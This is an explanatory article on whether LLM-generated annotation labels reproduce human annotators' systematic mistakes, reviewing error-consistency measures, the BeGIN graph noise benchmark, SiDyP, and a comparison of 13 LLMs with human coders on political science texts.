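# Do LLM-Generated Labels Reproduce the Systematic Mistakes of Human Annotators?

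## What it means for two annotators to make the same mistake

Data annotation means assigning labels to items, for example marking an email as spam or a photograph as showing a truck. Developers train machine learning models on some labelled items and test them on others. Social scientists use labels to turn thousands of essays or news reports into numbers they can analyse. Trained experts and crowd workers used to do nearly all of this work. Researchers recruit crowd workers online, pay them per task and usually give them little training. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the labelling.

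People and LLMs both get labels wrong. Do they make the same mistakes? And can LLM mistakes substitute for human ones when someone trains a model on flawed labels or tests a training method designed to handle them?

Collecting real human errors is slow because a researcher needs both the flawed labels and a trustworthy set to check them against. If LLM errors were similar enough to human ones, an LLM could produce a realistic flawed dataset cheaply. Otherwise, a training method that looks robust against LLM errors may fail on data that people labelled. Replacing human annotators with an LLM also carries a risk, because the errors can move to different items even if their number stays the same. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that labelling errors can bias later statistical analyses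 even when accuracy looks high.

### Errors and reasonable disagreement

An annotator is any person or model that assigns labels. To count an annotator's errors, researchers need a reference label for each item, which they treat as correct. Reference labels often come from experts or from a vote among several people, and they can be wrong too. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) distinguish how often an LLM's label matches the truth from how often it matches the human reference. Researchers can measure only the second, because nobody observes the truth. An LLM that repeats the experts' mistakes therefore scores higher, and the mistakes it shares with them are not counted as errors.

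Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset, whatever their source. Some are random errors, such as misclicks, which can happen on any item. Others are systematic errors, which recur predictably for a kind of item, a class or a group, as when an annotator takes every sarcastic review at face value. A vote among several annotators removes many random errors, because different people make them on different items, but it does little to remove a systematic error that most of the annotators share.

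Some departures from the reference label are not errors. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, calls plausible differences between annotators "human label variation", and prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves "annotation error" for labels that people assign for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. *VariErr NLI* (2024) introduces a dataset for separating error from variation, but acknowledges that the field lacks both a theory and a workable procedure for doing so. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) notes that on texts that human coders label differently, an LLM's departure from a human label need not be an error.

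### Three kinds of label noise

Suppose an annotator sorts 300 customer messages into complaints, questions and praise, and that the messages include 100 of each. A confusion matrix counts which labels each true class received:

| True class | Labelled complaint | Labelled question | Labelled praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Question | 5 | 94 | 1 |
| Praise | 1 | 3 | 96 |

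The annotator mislabeled 30 messages, an error rate of 10%. Dividing each row of the table by 100 gives a noise transition matrix, whose entry T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an item of true class i receives label j.

The crudest way to imitate this annotator is with uniform noise. A program replaces each label with a fixed probability δ, choosing evenly among the other classes, so with K classes each wrong label has probability δ/(K − 1). At δ = 0.10, every row of the table would have 90 correct labels and 5 in each of the two wrong classes. This matches the annotator's error rate but not the annotator's tendency to mistake complaints for questions.

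Class-dependent noise keeps that habit because it uses the annotator's actual matrix, so every complaint has a 16% chance of being labelled a "question", whatever its wording. With instance-dependent noise, the probability also varies with the individual message. For example, 20 of the 100 complaints might be phrased as questions ("Should a new kettle leak like this?"), and the annotator might label 15 of those as questions but only one of the other 80. If the same four complaints are labelled as praise, the complaint row is still 80, 16 and 4. But a model trained on these labels can learn the mistake, because most complaints phrased as questions are labelled as questions, whereas class-dependent noise scatters the mistakes among many similar complaints with correct labels.

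Human errors appear to be instance-dependent. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Three workers labeled each image, and 17 to 18% of individual labels were wrong. Workers confused trucks and automobiles in roughly 25 to 30% of cases, far more than other pairs, and tended to choose "automobile". Statistical tests showed that the errors depended on the image as well as the class, and training methods performed worse with these errors than with synthetic class-dependent noise.

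This matters for the second question because a substitute with the right error rate can still lead to the wrong conclusion about a training method. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produced label errors by blurring or otherwise degrading inputs before a pool of classifiers labelled them. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, failed on these labels in ways they had not when fallible classifiers produced a comparable level of noise.

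### Four levels of resemblance

The claim that an LLM errs "like a person" can mean at least four things, and they differ a lot in strength.

The weakest sense is that the two have the same error rate. A person and an LLM may each get 10% of the customer messages wrong but be wrong about different ones. Even LLMs of similar accuracy differ from each other. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers to the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among models that scored above 60%, pairs gave different answers on 16 to 38% of the questions.

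A stronger claim is that both annotators confuse the same classes, for instance that both label complaints as questions much more often than as praise. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, give the example of two systems with almost equal accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other bears for books. Their measure for this level removes the correct answers from each system's confusion matrix and compares the remaining errors class by class. It works even when the two systems labelled different items, so it can be used when only old confusion matrices survive. However, it doesn't show whether the errors fall on the same items. The 16 complaints that the person labelled as questions and the 16 that the LLM labelled as questions could be 32 different messages.

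The next level is whether two annotators make errors on the same items. Checking this requires both to have labelled the same messages, so that we can compare which ones each got right and wrong.

Two annotators make the same mistake in the strongest sense when they give the same wrong label to the same items. Xu and colleagues compare this to a multiple-choice exam. When two students miss the same question, a teacher learns a little, but when they keep choosing the same wrong option, they may well share a misunderstanding, or the question may be badly worded. Their measure, misclassification agreement, considers only items that both annotators got wrong and calculates how often the wrong labels match beyond chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they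 picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. That result covers only pairs of models, so it doesn't show how closely models' mistakes resemble people's.

The levels are not strictly ordered, because two annotators can fail on the same items and still confuse different classes. When a task has only two labels, such as hateful or not hateful, two annotators who are both wrong about an item must have given it the same wrong label, so the two strongest levels are equivalent.

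### Measuring errors on the same items

Two accurate annotators will be right together most of the time even if they have nothing in common, so raw agreement misleads. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this by introducing error consistency, which applies a standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, to whether answers are correct:

κ = (observed agreement in correctness − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

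Two annotators agree in correctness on an item when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). κ compares the observed agreement with this expected value. It is 0 when they are equal and 1 when the annotators are right and wrong on exactly the same items.

If two annotators each label the same 1,000 items with 80% accuracy and their errors are independent, we expect them to be both right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the items. If the observed proportion is 0.80, then κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Each annotator makes 200 errors, and exactly one of them is wrong on 200 items. Because they make the same number of errors, each is the only one wrong on 100 of those items. Each annotator's other 100 errors are on items that both get wrong, compared with 40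 expected by chance.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ, for two equally accurate annotators, as the share of outcomes that one would have to copy from the other, acting independently on the rest, to produce the overlap. Copying 37.5% of outcomes would transfer 75 errors, and the other 625 items would add about 25 shared errors by chance, for a total of 100.

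This reading of κ is unreliable when the two accuracies differ. Suppose the LLM is 95% accurate and the person 80%. Even if all the LLM's errors fall on items the person also got wrong, agreement reaches only 0.85 against an expected 0.77, and κ cannot exceed about 0.35. A low value between a strong LLM and a crowd worker may therefore reflect little more than the gap in accuracy. κ is also imprecise in small samples. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 items the 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also object that the formula counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and they propose a measure that counts them as disagreement.

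A value of κ should also be compared with the κ between two people, since people don't all err on the same items either. Geirhos and colleagues found that the errors of the image classifiers of the time overlapped more with one another than people's errors did, while the overlap between classifiers and people was close to chance in two of three experiments with altered images. Models' errors have since become more human-like. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on both images and text come closest to human error patterns over a range of image distortions, but that no model approaches the overlap between one person and another.

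### Shared difficulty is not yet a shared mistake

Two annotators can make mistakes on the same items just because those items are hard, even if they share no misconception. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 items above are so easy that both annotators always label them correctly. On the other 400, each annotator guesses independently and is right half the time. Each is then 80% accurate overall. Both are wrong on a quarter of the 400 hard items, which is 100 items, and κ is again 0.375.

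Something similar probably happens among people too. If the workers in Wei and colleagues' data had made errors independently at their measured rates, about 56% of images would have received three correct labels. The actual share was just under 60%, so the errors clustered somewhat on the same images. Blurry photographs could explain that even if the workers shared no bias.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the measured correlation between models' errors can depend on the baseline. The errors of 72 LLMs on 14,042 questions looked strongly correlated against a baseline built only from each model's accuracy. When the researchers added an estimate of each question's difficulty, the correlations shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative.

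Correcting for question difficulty can hide shared mistakes, because the difficulty estimates came from the same models' answers. If every annotator in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them was indistinguishable from noise, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models.

One way to account for difficulty is to estimate it from a separate group of annotators. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied six leading models that judged which of two responses was better, and used smaller open-weight models to measure how hard each comparison was. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the average error correlation among the leading models on one dataset (from 0.465 to 0.467) and lowered it only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Difficulty for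 weak models thus explained little of the overlap, although some items may be hard specifically for strong models. Another check is whether annotators choose the same wrong label. Annotators who guess independently among many options will spread their errors across the wrong ones, so a repeated preference for the same wrong label is better evidence of a shared mistake than errors on the same items alone.

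### What the structure of errors does to a result

Yang and Wang built a simulation that shows why an equal error rate is not enough. In it, a researcher studies whether a new antibiotic causes adverse events such as rashes, and needs an annotator to mark which of 10,000 patient records mention such an event. About half the simulated patients received the new drug and the rest an older one. The true effect of the new drug was 1.0 on the log-odds scale, so it multiplied the odds of an adverse event by about 2.7. Three simulated annotators labelled the records, and Yang and Wang estimated the effect from each set of labels.

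| How the annotator errs | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips any label at random, with probability 15% | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events among patients on the new drug, 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events among patients on the new drug, 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Random errors blurred the difference between the groups and pulled the estimate towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation bias. Errors that depended on the treatment group could move the estimate in either direction. The annotator that missed events among patients on the new drug made the drug look much safer than it was, and the annotator with the opposite bias made it look more dangerous. The estimate is unbiased only if errors average out to zero at every combination of the variables under study, and overall accuracy does not show whether they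 do.

The less accurate annotator's estimate is only slightly better than that of the annotator that overstates the effect (off by 0.38, against 0.43). Comparing the two accurate annotators is more informative, because their accuracy differs by only 0.2 percentage points, yet replacing one with the other moves the estimate from 0.37 to 1.43. If one were a person and the other an LLM, someone who checked only their error rates would conclude that the LLM was a faithful substitute.

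Yang and Wang chose those error patterns, so the simulation shows what can happen but not how often it does. Their re-analyses of two published studies suggest that the problem is real. The first study was a trial of a reading programme for first- and second-graders. Its estimated effect on the children's argumentative writing was 0.44 with human graders' scores, but between 0.19 and 0.35 with scores from eight LLMs. The second study used crowd workers' labels and found that Russian state television linked Russian officials with good economic news more than with bad. Labels from two of the eight LLMs reversed that finding. Both re-analyses compare LLM labels with human labels, which contain errors of their own, so they cannot show whose mistakes caused the differences.

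## A graph benchmark that treats LLM mistakes as human ones

Some researchers already use LLM errors as a stand-in for human ones. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BeGIN, a benchmark of ten graph datasets with deliberately flawed labels. A graph is a set of items (nodes) with links between them, such as research papers linked by citations or books linked because the same customers buy them. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies each node using its neighbours' content as well as its own, so one wrong label can also cause errors on nearby nodes.

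According to Kim and colleagues, all earlier studies of label noise in graphs used class-dependent noise. Some used uniform noise, and others used pairwise noise, which moves each affected label to the next class on the list. The BeGIN benchmark adds errors that depend on the individual node, including one set generated by an LLM.

### The claim and its two citations

Kim and colleagues justify this choice by saying that LLMs often show error patterns similar to people's, "including systematic biases, overgeneralization, and sensitivity to ambiguous wording". They cite two papers for this, but neither compares LLM errors with human errors.

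One, *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024), is about flawed training data. The researchers generated step-by-step solutions to arithmetic problems and had a program insert random errors into the steps. Some errors were local, such as a wrong digit that left the rest unchanged. Others carried through to every later step. Pythia-410m, a small language model, still learned addition perfectly when 70% of the digits in its training solutions were corrupted, but errors that carried through did far more damage. No person solved the problems, and the researchers deliberately put the errors they studied in the training data.

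In the other paper, *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and added simulated speech-recognition errors, scanning errors, grammatical mistakes, typos or irrelevant chat. All three models they tested became less accurate, with ChatGPT-3.5 losing between 2.5% and 8.2% depending on the type of noise. They studied people only as a source of messy text, using GPT-4 to check 500 real user inputs, and it found typos, grammatical mistakes or unrelated content in more than 40% of them. They also say they did not investigate semantic ambiguity in detail, so their paper cannot support the point about ambiguous wording.

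The claim could still be true. But the citations don't establish it, so any support would have to come from BeGIN's own data.

### How GPT-4o-mini's errors became label noise

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the text attached to each node and a list of classes to choose from. For Cora-ML, a set of 2,995 machine learning papers in seven topics, they told the model to act as a domain expert and "predict the most appropriate topic label". Asking for correct labels rather than human-like mistakes is a sensible way to collect an LLM's genuine errors, because a model told to imitate a careless worker would show only how it portrays one.

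The benchmark includes only some of those errors. GPT-4o-mini labelled every node twice, once with a justification and once without, and Kim and colleagues kept an error only if both labels differed from the reference label. All other nodes kept their reference labels. On Cora-ML, the model mislabelled 35.6% of papers when it gave no justification, 40.3% when it gave one, and 30.6% both times. The filter therefore discarded about a quarter of the errors the model made when it justified its labels.

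Kim and colleagues wanted to remove simple misclassifications and keep complex ones, but people make simple misclassifications too. Dropping errors that appear in only one of the two runs also makes the remaining noise more systematic than the LLM's errors as a whole.

Kim and colleagues take their example of a realistic error from History, a dataset of 41,551 books in 12 categories. GPT-4o-mini labelled Huston Smith's *Islam: A Concise Introduction* as "Middle East" instead of the reference label, "World". Its generated explanation was that Islam originated in the Middle East. They attribute the error to this association and consider it close to the mistakes real annotators make.

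Kim and colleagues did not ask anyone to label the book, though a person could well make the same mistake. The description they gave GPT-4o-mini calls Smith a teacher of "world religions", which might lead a hurried reader to choose "World" by an equally shallow association. It's also debatable whether "Middle East" is an error. Someone looking for books on Islam might reasonably look there, so the choice may be closer to human label variation.

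The same doubt applies to many of the other errors. The reference labels for the books are Amazon's categories. In Children, a dataset of 76,875 books in 24 categories, GPT-4o-mini's labels differed from Amazon's in both runs for 57.5% of the books. Even a GNN trained on Amazon's labels predicts only 49.6% of them correctly, which suggests that the text and links often don't reveal the category. Some of the "noise" may reflect Amazon's conventions for categorizing books, which a human annotator couldn't guess either.

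Kim and colleagues never compare an LLM error with a human one in the paper. They write that one of their artificial alternatives, which mislabels nodes according to a trained GNN's confidence, often fails to resemble real-world noise. But the analysis they point to compares it with other kinds of generated noise, including the LLM's, so in effect they use LLM noise as the standard for realism without having tested whether it is realistic.

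Such a test would not be hard to run. Several people could label a few hundred of the same books using the same text and categories. Researchers could then calculate error consistency between each person and the LLM, and compare it with the consistency between people. Similar data already exist for other tasks. NoiseBench, for example, includes labels for news text from both crowd workers and an LLM.

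### Why harm to training doesn't show realism

BeGIN measures how much each kind of noise harms a classifier. Kim and colleagues applied every kind at GPT-4o-mini's error rate, so differences in accuracy do not come from the number of wrong labels. The table gives results for GraphSAGE, the GNN that performed best overall.

| Dataset | Noise rate | Clean labels | Uniform noise | Pairwise noise | LLM noise |
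|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32.2% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| Photo | 35.6% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 66.1% | 59.3% |
| Cora-ML | 30.6% | 87.0% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| Children | 57.5% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 12.0% | 39.2% |

Uniform noise lowered GraphSAGE's score on History by less than one percentage point, while LLM noise lowered it by almost 17. Instance dependence alone cannot explain the difference. GraphSAGE still scored at least 81.5% when Kim and colleagues generated errors from a node's neighbours, from its resemblance to other classes or from a GNN's confidence. They conclude that the field needs models designed for the "more challenging and realistic noise patterns simulated by LLMs".

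Their results support "challenging" but not "realistic". Pairwise noise did more harm than LLM noise on Cora-ML and far more on Children, yet it's hard to imagine people labelling a book with whichever category happens to come next on a list. Performance collapsed on Children because, at a noise rate of 57.5%, most books in each category carry the next category's label, so a classifier that learns the pattern well will usually be wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise noise is impractical above 50%. But Cora-ML's rate is well below that, and pairwise noise still did more harm there than LLM noise.

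Errors that follow a consistent pattern are easy for a classifier to learn, which helps explain why LLM noise does so much damage. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower when errors were concentrated in a few wrong classes. They also generated each kind of noise ten times for Cora-ML and found that LLM errors kept falling on the same papers, whereas uniform noise fell on different ones each time.

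A rough calculation suggests that GraphSAGE did learn GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. If it had reproduced the LLM's labels perfectly, it would have scored about 67.8% on History, because 32.2% of those labels disagree with the reference. It scored 66.5%. It scored 70.3% on Cora-ML, where a perfect copy would have scored 69.4%, and 39.2% on Children, where a perfect copy would have scored 42.5%. This doesn't prove that GraphSAGE made the same errors as the LLM, but it is what we would expect if it had learned the LLM's mistakes along with its correct labels.

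Any consistent labelling habit would mislead a classifier in this way, whether or not many people share it. An annotator who filed every book on religion under the region where the religion began would have the same effect. LLM noise may even be more consistent than human noise, because one model produced every LLM label in BeGIN, while a crowd-labelled dataset mixes the habits of many workers, some of which cancel out.

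Researchers at DeepMind and Google had already compared simulated noise with human labels directly, though for images and without LLMs. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, trained a set of fallible image classifiers and let them label 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. About 50 people had labelled each of the same photographs. For every image, the researchers calculated the distance between the two distributions of labels:

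d = ½ Σ<sub>k</sub> |p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>|

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the share of simulated labels in class k and q<sub>k</sub> is the share of human labels. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At a noise rate of 13%, the classifiers' errors were slightly more human-like than the other two kinds of noise, with an average distance from the human labels of 0.180, compared with 0.196 for class-dependent noise and 0.207 for uniform noise. People had mislabelled only about 4.8% of the time, so Gu and colleagues had to multiply the human errors to reach 13%.

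They then compared how hard it was to learn from labels with each kind of noise. With equal shares of wrong labels, the classifiers' errors tended to be harder to learn from than random noise on tasks with two classes, but easier on tasks with more. All of BeGIN's datasets have at least five classes. On CIFAR-10, however, Wei and colleagues found that crowd workers' actual errors did more harm than class-dependent noise. This harm therefore depends on the task, the training method and how consistent the errors are, and it's a poor guide to whether people would make those errors.

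BeGIN is still useful to anyone who trains a GNN on LLM labels. Among the methods that ran on all ten datasets, plain GraphSAGE had the highest average accuracy with LLM noise, at 59.7%, ahead of every method designed for noisy labels. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kim and colleagues built those methods on a different network, GCN. The models also learned from GPT-4o-mini's persistent errors, and it's an open question whether the same ranking would hold for labels from human annotators.

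### "Real-world" labels that came from rules

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, reach a similar conclusion from confusion matrices. They introduce SiDyP, a method for correcting text classifiers trained on LLM labels. SiDyP uses the labels of similar texts to find candidates for the true label, then refines its choice with a diffusion model, which learns to recover the true label step by step from noise.

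Ye and colleagues compared several kinds of noise on SemEval to show why LLM noise needs its own method. Annotators of this dataset name the relation between two nouns in a sentence, such as cause and effect. The LLMs were much more accurate on some relations than on others, and their errors seemed to reflect connections between classes. Uniform noise had neither feature. They conclude that LLM noise is closer to real-world noise.

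They judged this by looking at the matrices and did not calculate how far apart they were. The LLM and synthetic labels also had error rates of about 50%, compared with 16% for the real-world labels. They cite the resemblance between different LLMs' matrices as further evidence that LLM errors reflect relationships between classes. This resemblance is reasonable evidence that LLMs share errors with each other, but it doesn't show that people make the same errors.

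The larger problem is that the "real-world" labels come from 164 labelling functions, small programs that each assign a label when a text meets some condition. Ye and colleagues say that subject matter experts wrote these functions. They took the functions' outputs from *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for training with such programs. *WRENCH* took the functions' rules from *NERO* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2019).

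To create these rules, Zhou and colleagues used a program to extract frequent word sequences from a large body of text, then asked human annotators which relation, if any, each sequence expressed. For instance, an annotator might decide that "founded" between a person's name and a company's means that the person founded the company. The program then gave that label to every sentence with a matching sequence.

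People judged phrases, and a program labelled the sentences. Some errors will have come from people misjudging a phrase. Others arise when the phrase means something different in a particular sentence, which a person reading the whole sentence might have noticed.

Ye and colleagues combined the functions by majority vote, which normally removes some errors. But Zhang and colleagues report that each function covers only 0.77% of the sentences on average. That is about 1.3 functions per sentence, so most sentences had too few votes for a majority to correct an error.

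Ye and colleagues say SiDyP's performance further confirms that LLM noise is similar to real-world noise. On SemEval, SiDyP beat DyGen, a strong earlier method, by an average of 5.21 percentage points with LLM labels and 3.26 points with synthetic noise. They reason that DyGen performs better with synthetic noise because that noise is simpler.

Their own results suggest the opposite. The 3.26 figure is the average of four leads, including the one on real-world labels. Without that lead, the average for synthetic noise is 3.15 points. The lead on real-world labels is 3.56 points, which is much closer to the synthetic average than to the LLM average.

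This is also weak evidence, because SiDyP's lead varies from 2.90 to 10.43 points between sets of LLM labels and from 1.20 to 6.47 points between types of synthetic noise. Even a convincing match would show only that LLM errors resemble those of word-matching rules.

### Three ways an LLM could share human mistakes

Neither paper shows that LLMs make the same mistakes as human annotators, but there are good reasons to expect some overlap. The item may be ambiguous, the LLM may have learned the same associations from human writing, or it may have memorised published labels. The cause matters because it affects whether the overlap would carry over to a new dataset.

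Ambiguous items can mislead a person and an LLM in the same way when the instructions leave a gap. Suppose a codebook tells annotators to mark news about the economy but does not mention football transfer fees. Both may mark an article about a record transfer, even though the researcher didn't want it marked. Adding a rule about sport should remove the shared error. LLMs could be quite good at reproducing mistakes like this on new data, because the cause lies in the text and the codebook. But many of these cases will be human label variation rather than error.

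**Learned associations.** Kim and colleagues expect LLMs to simulate human decisions because the models learn from large amounts of human writing. If writers often mention Islam and the Middle East together, an LLM can learn that association and apply it where it doesn't belong. Unlike errors from ambiguity, these errors should persist when the wording is clear and lean in a predictable direction. A researcher could check this by replacing Islam with Buddhism in the book's title and description and seeing whether both people and the LLM switch to an Asian category.

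This route should also apply to new datasets, but only for some kinds of human error. Text contains people's associations but much less information about the mistakes workers make when they are tired after 400 items, click the wrong button or hurry because the task pays a fixed amount. Developers also train LLMs further after they have learned from text, partly to change how they respond to sensitive subjects, and this could weaken or even reverse a bias learned from the text.

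Many standard datasets are available online with their labels. An LLM that saw one during training might have memorised its labels and repeat them, even when they are wrong. It would then appear to imitate the original annotators very precisely, including their random slips, which an LLM has no other way of predicting.

Memorised mistakes are also hard to detect without rechecking the labels, because the published label usually serves as the reference. BeGIN's datasets are built from public sources, so GPT-4o-mini may have seen some of their labels. But it disagreed with over 30% of the labels in Cora-ML on both attempts, so any recall was far from complete.

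An LLM that has memorised an old benchmark's labels could match every known annotation error in it and still make quite different mistakes from people on new texts, which have no published labels to recall. To find out whether an LLM can stand in for human annotators, researchers therefore need to test it on items whose labels it cannot have seen.

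## Ambiguous texts and unclear coding rules

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* concludes that people and LLMs have difficulty with the same texts because the texts, or the rules for labelling them, are ambiguous. Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean, doctoral students at Harvard, relabelled texts from 14 published political science studies. The LLMs could not have memorised these new labels. They then gave the same codebooks to 13 LLMs and 165 crowd workers and looked at where the labels differed.

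### The same codebook for people and models

Nakamura and colleagues took one concept and 100 random texts from each study. Every annotator answered yes or no to questions such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, whether a speech at the United Nations presents climate change as a security threat, and whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive language.

Most of the studies had no published codebook, so the researchers wrote new ones from the articles' descriptions, using GPT-5.5 for first drafts. Each codebook contained a definition of about ten words, short rules for "yes", "no" and borderline cases, some keywords, and summaries of the article and its data. The three coders worked separately and didn't discuss difficult texts, because the models would not have had access to any understanding they reached in conversation. The LLMs ranged from Mistral 7B, a small model from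 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

α is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. It can be low even when raw agreement is high. The coders agreed on 90% of judgements about whether diplomats' recollections concerned commercial issues, but α was 0.37, because few texts concerned them and coders who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance. Across the 14 tasks, α between the three people ranged from 0.87 for attacks on an opponent to −0.02 for emotive language.

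Nakamura and colleagues split the tasks into the seven on which people agreed more (α above 0.4) and the seven on which they agreed less.

| Measure | Higher-agreement tasks | Lower-agreement tasks |
|---|---|---|
| α between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| α between an LLM and a person (all models except Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Share of clear texts on which LLMs matched a held-out person | 0.89 | 0.81 |
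| Share of ambiguous texts on which LLMs matched a held-out person | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement between LLMs when people were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement between LLMs when people were split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Except for Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and both rates were lower on the harder tasks. The last four rows concern individual texts rather than overall rates, so they bear more directly on whether people and LLMs have trouble with the same items.

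For the "held-out" rows, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder at a time. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, then measured how often each LLM matched the held-out coder. With three coders and two possible labels, the held-out coder on an ambiguous text must agree with one of the other two, and so always has the majority label. The 0.66 is therefore roughly how often the models chose the majority label when the coders split two to one, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. The models tended to side with the majority, though this could partly be because people and models both favoured whichever label was more common in the task.

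The last two rows use Gini impurity, which for yes-or-no labels is

G = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that answered "yes". G is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. It can be read as the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ (allowing the same model to be drawn twice). If one of 13 models dissents, G is 0.14, and if two dissent it is 0.26. The rise from 0.075 to 0.250 is therefore like going from a single dissenter on every second text to almost two dissenters on every text.

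A single model can show the same pattern when its instructions change. Nakamura and colleagues divided their prompt into six components, such as the definition, the classification rules and the request to reason step by step, and ran seven open-weight models with all 64 combinations. For six of the models, labels varied more across prompts on texts that had divided people. In the higher-agreement tasks, G across the 64 prompts for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was 0.041 on texts where people were unanimous and 0.165 on texts where they split. The exception was Mistral 7B, whose labels were unstable on both kinds of text, but slightly less so on those that divided people.

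Rerunning one model with an identical prompt was a less reliable way to identify texts that people disagree on. Over ten runs with some randomness in the output, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided people and 11% of the others. Google's two Gemma models hardly ever changed their labels on either kind of text. A model may therefore give the same label every time to a text that careful readers would dispute.

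### Experts and crowd workers

Expertise did not seem to settle the difficult cases, though the test was small. The three students may not have known enough about medieval statecraft or World Bank loans, so five political scientists with doctorates in relevant areas also labelled some texts. Two labelled 20 texts about climate security, and three labelled 20 World Bank loan conditions. In each task, half were texts on which the LLMs had agreed most, and half were texts on which they had agreed least. Pairs of experts agreed 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, the same rates as the three students.

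Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that were hard for the LLMs. Each of the 165 workers labelled 20 texts from one task, again half easy and half hard for the LLMs. Average G among workers was 0.242 on the easy texts and 0.379 on the hard ones. G is about 0.24 when one worker in seven disagrees with the rest and about 0.38 when one in four does.

So the workers disagreed a fair amount even on texts that were easy for the models. They also agreed less with the three coders than the LLMs did on the same 20 texts per task (average α of 0.20, against 0.33). Crowd workers seem to share the LLMs' difficulty with ambiguous texts but also to make many mistakes on other texts, perhaps because they read quickly or misunderstand the instructions.

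If LLM labels are used in place of crowd labels, disagreement between LLMs could help identify which texts crowd workers would disagree about, but it would understate how often workers make mistakes on easy texts. A simulated pool of annotators that disagrees equally often on every text would not help identify the texts that workers disagree about.

### The missing reference labels

These results are good evidence that LLMs and people find the same texts hard. Nakamura and colleagues had no reference label to check the answers against, so the results don't show that LLMs and people also make the same mistakes.

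When there are only two labels and one is correct, a person and an LLM that are both wrong must have chosen the same label, so their mistake would appear as agreement. If all three coders and all 13 models misread a rule in the same way, the text would count as clear, and the mistake would make the models look more reliable.

One of their supplementary tests comes closer to what is needed. To check that their results didn't depend on the codebooks they had written, they repeated the exercise on three studies with detailed published codebooks. In all three, LLMs again disagreed with each other more on texts that the coders had disagreed on. One study was BFRS, a dataset of political violence in Pakistan with 12 event types and a label from the original researchers for each event. Someone could count how often a student and an LLM chose the same label when both differed from the original. Frequent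 matches would suggest shared mistakes, if the original labels were right.

Nakamura and colleagues used the BFRS labels only to compare rates of agreement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at α = 0.64 and 0.67, while the three students averaged 0.46. The models may have followed the long codebook more carefully than the students did. But BFRS came out in 2015, so the models may also have seen its labels in training.

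### The case that disagreement isn't error

Nakamura and colleagues would object to looking for mistakes that LLMs and human annotators share, at least on ambiguous texts, because they argue that the labels for such texts are often not mistaken.

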